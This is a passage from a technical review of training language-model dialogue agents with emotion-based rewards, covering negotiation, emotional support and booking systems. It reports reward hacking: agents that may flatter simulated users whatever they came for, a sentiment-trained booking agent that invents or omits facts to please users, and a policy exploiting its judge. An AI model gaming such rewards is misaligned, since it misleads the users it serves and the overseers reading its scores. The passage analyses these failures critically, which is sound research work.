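In debt negotiation, the full method raised the small model's utility from 8.8 to 72.2. The same two stages reached 38.4 without the emotion channel, and the judge stage reached only 11.5 without the channel or the warm start. Long and colleagues conclude that removing the emotion channel substantially reduces utility. But in the rescue task, removing it raised utility from 30.0 to 64.2. The two differences are almost equal in size and about equally hard to attribute to chance. Averaged over the four tasks, the channel raised utility by about seven points.

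Nearly three-quarters of the improvement in debt negotiation did not require an emotion in the prompt. Supervised training on the best messages alone took the model from 8.8 to 55.0. But those messages still contained the emotions that a large model had written into them, so the trained model may have learned some emotional tactics without labels.

This also makes the comparison unfair to the models without emotion, because they had to imitate messages written under 28 different emotional instructions without seeing the instruction for each one. As the researchers point out, such a model has to average over several styles. Its poor result shows that hiding the instructions hurts a model trained on this data. Testing whether emotion itself helps would require recording another 8,000 dialogues with no emotional instructions, or with instructions to vary something else, such as the size of the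 next concession.

Variety alone could explain part of the effect. Random emotions raised the large model's utility in debt negotiation from 5.0 to 40.6, about 60 per cent of the gain from the learned selector. This may be because a model told to change its tone every turn is less likely to repeat the same demand until the talks fail. Over all four tasks, the learned selector averaged 29.1 and random emotions averaged 31.1.

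The selector's worst result came in surgical scheduling, where it reached an agreement in every test scenario but scored 0, meaning it never improved on its counterpart's opening figure. The return may have encouraged this, since it is much higher for accepting that figure than for failing to agree, although results with debtors were good under the same formula.

Several of these differences are unreliable because the test sets are small. In surgical scheduling, the average and spread of the full method's results are consistent with nine complete successes and 11 agreements that gained nothing, while the large model's result without emotions is consistent with seven successes. A difference of two scenarios out of 20 could easily be due to chance.

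It is also hard to tell whether the final judge stage helps. With DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o as the debtor, the full method scored 14.7 and 8.9 points higher than the version with only the selector and warm start, but neither difference reached conventional significance. When the researchers replaced the judge's grades with DeepSeek-V3's, the two judges agreed on which of two messages was better only 59.3 per cent of the time. The policy trained on the new grades still scored 63.5, not significantly below the original's 68.9. If two judges that disagree so often produce similar agents, their grades probably contribute little to the result.

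A larger test, on 100 new debt scenarios with DeepSeek-V3, gives firmer evidence for the method as a whole. The full method scored 65.1, while six models trained on the same data with other offline methods scored between 39.8 and 58.3. Four of the six differences were significant. Another offline method, A-LoL, used the same selector and warm start but trained only on messages with a positive advantage. It scored 77.5 on the original 20 debt scenarios, above the full method's 72.2, but scored lower than the full method on the other three tasks.

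### Would online training be slower and less stable?

Long and colleagues estimate that an online update would take about 680 seconds and an offline update about 5. A negotiation takes 75 seconds, and grading 18 messages takes another 180. With 16 negotiations per update and six running at once, that gives

$$\frac{16 \times (75 + 180)}{6} = 680 \text{ seconds}.$$

The ratio of more than 130 leaves out the time needed to record the offline dialogues. At the same speeds, generating and grading 8,000 dialogues would take about 3.9 days, and 2,000 offline updates would add under three hours. The online run of 2,000 updates would take 15.7 days, so the whole offline process is about four times faster. The researchers can also reuse the recorded dialogues for every stage and ablation. Outside models cost only about $45 across all four tasks.

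The researchers also say that online training would be less stable, because the model would learn from noisy grades without the warm start and KL penalty. They ran no online training to test this, and an online method could use both safeguards. Liu and colleagues' price negotiator, described earlier, is a partial counterexample. It trained online with neither safeguard and recovered from its deadlock, though its reward came from the price instead of a judge.

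The training logs show that the offline updates stayed small. In the debt task, the selector's main loss fell from about 0.9 to 0.32 and then levelled off, and the warm-start loss fell from 2.15 to about 0.7. The researchers logged judge-stage runs on three tasks. The probability ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 at all 493 logged points, and the KL divergence exceeded 0.5 at only eight.

The logs for the judge stage come from runs without the emotion channel, so they don't show how the full method behaved. Stable training also doesn't guarantee a better agent. In the debt tests, the judge stage without emotions cut the agreement rate from 90 to 50 per cent, although the logged updates for this kind of training looked stable and the reward signal rose. This may be partly due to the risk described at the start, that the grades apply to messages in recorded dialogues but the agent has to finish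 dialogues of its own.

### When the counterpart is unfamiliar

The full method transferred well to large models not used in its training, with a utility of 68.9 against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Against Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, its utility fell to 13.3 and it reached agreement in a quarter of the scenarios. The training in expression seems to have caused the drop, because the untrained 7B model with only the emotion selector scored 62.1 against the same debtor, but 17.2 after the warm start. Messages that work on a large model may contain arguments or hints that a small one does not follow.

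The agent also did badly in a tournament where the trained and untrained agents played both creditor and debtor. As creditor, the full method reached agreement in 5 to 15 per cent of negotiations, with a utility between 4.7 and 14.4. The agents trained against a fixed partner in *IB-RL* had similar trouble with copies of themselves. The creditor was trained offline on recordings of a neutral debtor, so it had no chance to adapt to a debtor trained to hold out.

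### Preferred replies and emotional strategies

In *PRISMA*, Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) train an agent to manage the other person's emotions while negotiating job offers and the division of camping supplies. Its actions are 12 strategies, including active listening, taking the other person's perspective, and positive framing, which emphasises gains over losses. The strategies are meant to strengthen good feelings or calm bad ones and, unlike the emotions in EmoDistill, include no anger or threats.

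Before each reply, the agent writes a chain of reasoning that identifies the user's emotion, its cause and how the user interprets the situation. The agent then considers another viewpoint, reframes any limiting belief, and selects and justifies a strategy. For example, if a job candidate confidently demands a high salary, the agent might connect the demand to a wish for recognition, choose positive framing, and answer with a counter-offer that stresses promotion.

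After a supervised start, training alternates between two steps. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without new dialogues or a separate reward model. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),$$

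where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. The other step is self-training, in which the agent writes reasoning for unlabelled dialogues and adds its most confident examples to the supervised data.

DPO avoids the noise of live negotiation, but its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two replies. If training halves the probability of the preferred reply and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, the loss falls even though both are less likely. The lost probability goes to replies that resemble neither of them and that nobody has compared. In self-training, an agent that is confidently wrong about people's emotions will add its own errors to the data.

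Kajare and colleagues report more appropriate emotional responses and more effective negotiation in automatic and human evaluations. ChatGPT generated the 840 job dialogues and 1,648 camping dialogues, including those reserved for testing, so the automatic scores partly measure how closely the agent's emotional responses resemble ChatGPT's. A candidate who feels understood may still have accepted a lower salary, which counts as success here only because the agent serves the employer.

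### A simulated feeling as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user's emotion score as the whole reward. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, comforts or advises a user played by DeepSeek-V3. Each user has a personality, a detailed problem, and a hidden intention, such as wanting advice or praise. After every reply, the simulator generates reasoning about how the reply made the user feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the user's next message. The user leaves if the score falls to 0. The reward for the dialogue is the final score divided by 100.

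The researchers trained on 500 scenarios and tested on 100 others. They compared PPO with GRPO, and they also compared agents that replied directly with agents that wrote out their reasoning first. The table gives the average final emotion score, the share of support dialogues that ended below 10, and the score in everyday chat, which the training did not cover.

| Training | Reasoning first | Support score | Failures | Everyday chat |
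|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |

On emotional support, the best agent scored close to much larger models such as GPT-4o (79.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4). This comparison favours the agent, because it had trained with the same kind of user that tested it and the larger models had not. In everyday chat it scored 62.1, well below GPT-4o (80.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.3). Its scores fell slightly in mathematics (1.2 points) and instruction following (1.8), and rose by 1.3 in programming.

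The PPO agent that replied without reasoning first suffered what the researchers call a catastrophic collapse. It finished at 56.7 on the 30 test scenarios they tracked during training, compared with 79.7 for the PPO agent that reasoned first. GRPO was stable with or without reasoning. In *Turn-PPO*'s puzzle and shopping tasks, however, GRPO crashed and PPO did not.

Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO is steadier and PPO has a higher ceiling. The evidence for a higher ceiling is mixed, because GRPO with reasoning had the best score, 83.8, on the same 30 scenarios. In their discussion of conversational style, they also give GRPO's benchmark score as 77.7 instead of 72.0, which would leave PPO only 1.5 points ahead.

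Reasoning raised the support score by 17.5 points under PPO and 3.7 under GRPO. However, the agents that reasoned were also told to consider "emotionally intelligent reply strategies", while the others were advised to be brief, casual and colloquial, so some of the advantage may come from these instructions. Testing an agent that reasons freely but receives the same style advice as the agents that did not reason would separate the two effects.

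### Easier users taught more

The researchers also trained PPO agents with a more demanding user, who never reveals the hidden intention and responds well only when the agent addresses it. When they gave both users the same replies, the ordinary user's emotion score rose after 52.4 per cent of them and the demanding user's after 33.1 per cent.

The agent that reasoned first scored 66.4 on the ordinary test when trained with the demanding user, compared with 79.2 when trained with the ordinary user. The direct agent trained with the demanding user scored only 19.8, barely above the untrained model. Even when tested with the demanding user, agents trained with the ordinary user did better, scoring 59.6 against 44.7 with reasoning and 47.7 against 25.9 without it.

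A likely reason is that the demanding user gives too few useful rewards early in training. The results don't rule out using demanding users later in training. An agent could train with the ordinary user until it regularly succeeds and then switch to the demanding one, but the researchers did not test this.

### Can anyone verify the feeling?

Wang and colleagues call their reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the emotion score from the user's personality, goals and conversation, and records the reasons. In mathematics, a verifiable reward compares an answer with a solution that is correct whatever the grader thinks. Wang and colleagues' reward is closer to the score of an LLM judge that grades from the user's point of view, because a simulated user has no feeling apart from the number the language model produces. A reader can check whether the stated reasons are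 consistent with the character, but not whether the number is right.

The researchers also cite strong correlations between the final score and established psychological measures of empathy. These correlations support using the score to compare ordinary models, but they are weaker evidence when a model has been trained to raise the score. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, found that their policy learned to exploit a judge whose grades had agreed well with those of better graders.

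The users' design lets an agent please them without helping them. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the agent to agree. An agent that sees some fault on the user's side would lose reward for saying so. In another 57, the user wants sincere praise for something they did, and the reward does not depend on whether they deserve it. According to the appendix, the ordinary user may also respond well to general encouragement even when the agent ignores the user's actual goal.

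The agents' behaviour changed as these incentives suggest. Praise and deep empathy became much more common during training, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Yet half the training scenarios involve users who want advice, analysis or help reflecting on their own part. The agents may have served some of these users by asking well-chosen questions, and a separate judge found their suggestions better than the untrained model's. But the pattern also fits an agent that learned to make people feel better whatever they came for.

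Wang and colleagues tested for one exploit, longer replies, and found that length did not explain the gains, but they did not test for flattery. A simple test would give the agent pairs of stories that differ only in whether the user was at fault, told by users who want to hear that they weren't. A flattering agent would reassure the user in both cases instead of answering them differently, as a helpful agent would.

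### The emotion advantage

Customer service offers a better test, because a program can check whether the customer got what they asked for. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained LUSTER, a system that helps people find and book hotels, trains and restaurants. At each turn it predicts the user's emotion, identifies the request, searches a database, and picks an action and an emotional tone before it replies.

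To reward positive emotion, the training program samples several replies to the same message and has a simulated user react to each. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The emotion advantage is GRPO's group advantage applied to a single turn. If the reactions to four replies are satisfied, neutral, neutral and dissatisfied, the replies' advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four reactions are alike, the program discards the group.

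As in *RTPO*, the replies share the same history, so earlier events cancel out of the comparison. But the measure covers only the user's next reaction, and "Your room is booked" will please a guest now even if no booking exists. The researchers therefore add a second advantage, which a pair of critics estimates from the success of the whole dialogue.

The comparison of the rewards used 3,000 simulated dialogues per system. Sentiment is the average emotion on a scale from −1 to 1, and concept errors are facts that a reply omits or invents.

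| Training of the Llama model | Task success | Sentiment | Concept errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no emotion | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Supervised, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Then RL for sentiment | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Then RL for task success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Then RL for both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training for sentiment alone produced the happiest users and the lowest success rate. The agent also made more factual errors, and Feng and colleagues suggest that it could please the simulated user even when it gave false or incomplete information. RLVER's agents might have shown a similar trade-off if its scenarios had included an outcome that could be checked.

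The trade-off did not appear with another base model, Phi-3.5-mini, where training for sentiment alone raised the success rate from 47.5 to 49.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that different models exploit the reward in different ways.

The benefit of adding emotion to a reward for success is also uncertain. Most of the gain in task success came from rewarding success. With Llama, adding emotion raised the success rate by 1.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance with 3,000 dialogues per condition. With Phi, it raised the rate by 0.4 points and slightly lowered sentiment, from 0.324 to 0.316.

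### Appraisal theory and EmoLLM

Both emotion rewards depend on a simulator's reaction. *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds appraisal theory to explain where reactions come from. The theory holds that people's emotions follow from how they evaluate an event in relation to their goals, their needs and their ability to cope, rather than directly from the event. If a seller refuses an offer, a buyer with another shop next door may not mind, while one who needs the item tonight may panic. An agent that understands the difference would address the second buyer's deadline before trying to soothe them.

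EmoLLM turns the theory into a fixed order of reasoning. The model writes down the facts and the user's needs from the dialogue. It uses these to derive an appraisal, uses the appraisal to derive an emotion, and then uses all four to choose a strategy for the reply. This order is a structured prior on how the parts may influence each other, and the model learns what to put in each part. It first learns the format in a warm start, from dialogues annotated with knowledge about emotions and from examples by a stronger model.

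The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO and a simulated user. After each reply, the model takes the user's perspective and predicts how the user's needs, appraisal and emotion will change. A judge scores how plausible and consistent the prediction is. On its own, this reward would not favour kind or useful replies, because an agent that insults the user and predicts that they will be hurt could still score highly. The incentive for better replies has to come from the rest of the reward, in which the judge grades factual reliability, the quality of the reasoning and the user's predicted emotional path. But the model being trained makes those predictions, so it might raise its reward by predicting a happier user, as long as the prediction sounds plausible.

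The model can also look several steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after step $n$ changes the estimated value of a reply by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. With a discount of 0.9, the limit falls only from 9 to 7.29 times that reward as $n$ goes from one to three. The proof also leaves out errors in the predictions themselves. The experiments are more informative: results improved up to three steps, and further steps added little.

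In emotional support, EmoLLM's training raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 88.7 to 92.1 per cent and its rating for appropriate empathy from 3.84 to 4.92 out of 5. RLVER's method reached 91.1 per cent and 4.10 in the same test. EmoLLM's success rate fell to 86.4 per cent without the appraisal structure, to 87.2 per cent without the rewards for predicting the user's reaction, and to 90.2 per cent without the warm start.

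These results suggest that the structure helped, but they do not show that appraisal theory was the reason. Reasoning before replying also helped RLVER's agents, whose reasoning was not based on that theory. Testing the theory's contribution would require a comparison with an agent that reasons at the same length under the same rewards, but puts the parts in a different order or chooses its own. Language models simulated the users and supplied most of the scores, so it is also unknown whether people would notice the improvement.

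EmoLLM's clearest advantage over rewarding feelings alone is its separate reward for factual reliability. In medical consultations, the warm start reduced factual accuracy from 87.5 to 76.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 91.9 per cent. The researchers attribute part of this recovery to the factual reward, but they did not train a version without that reward.
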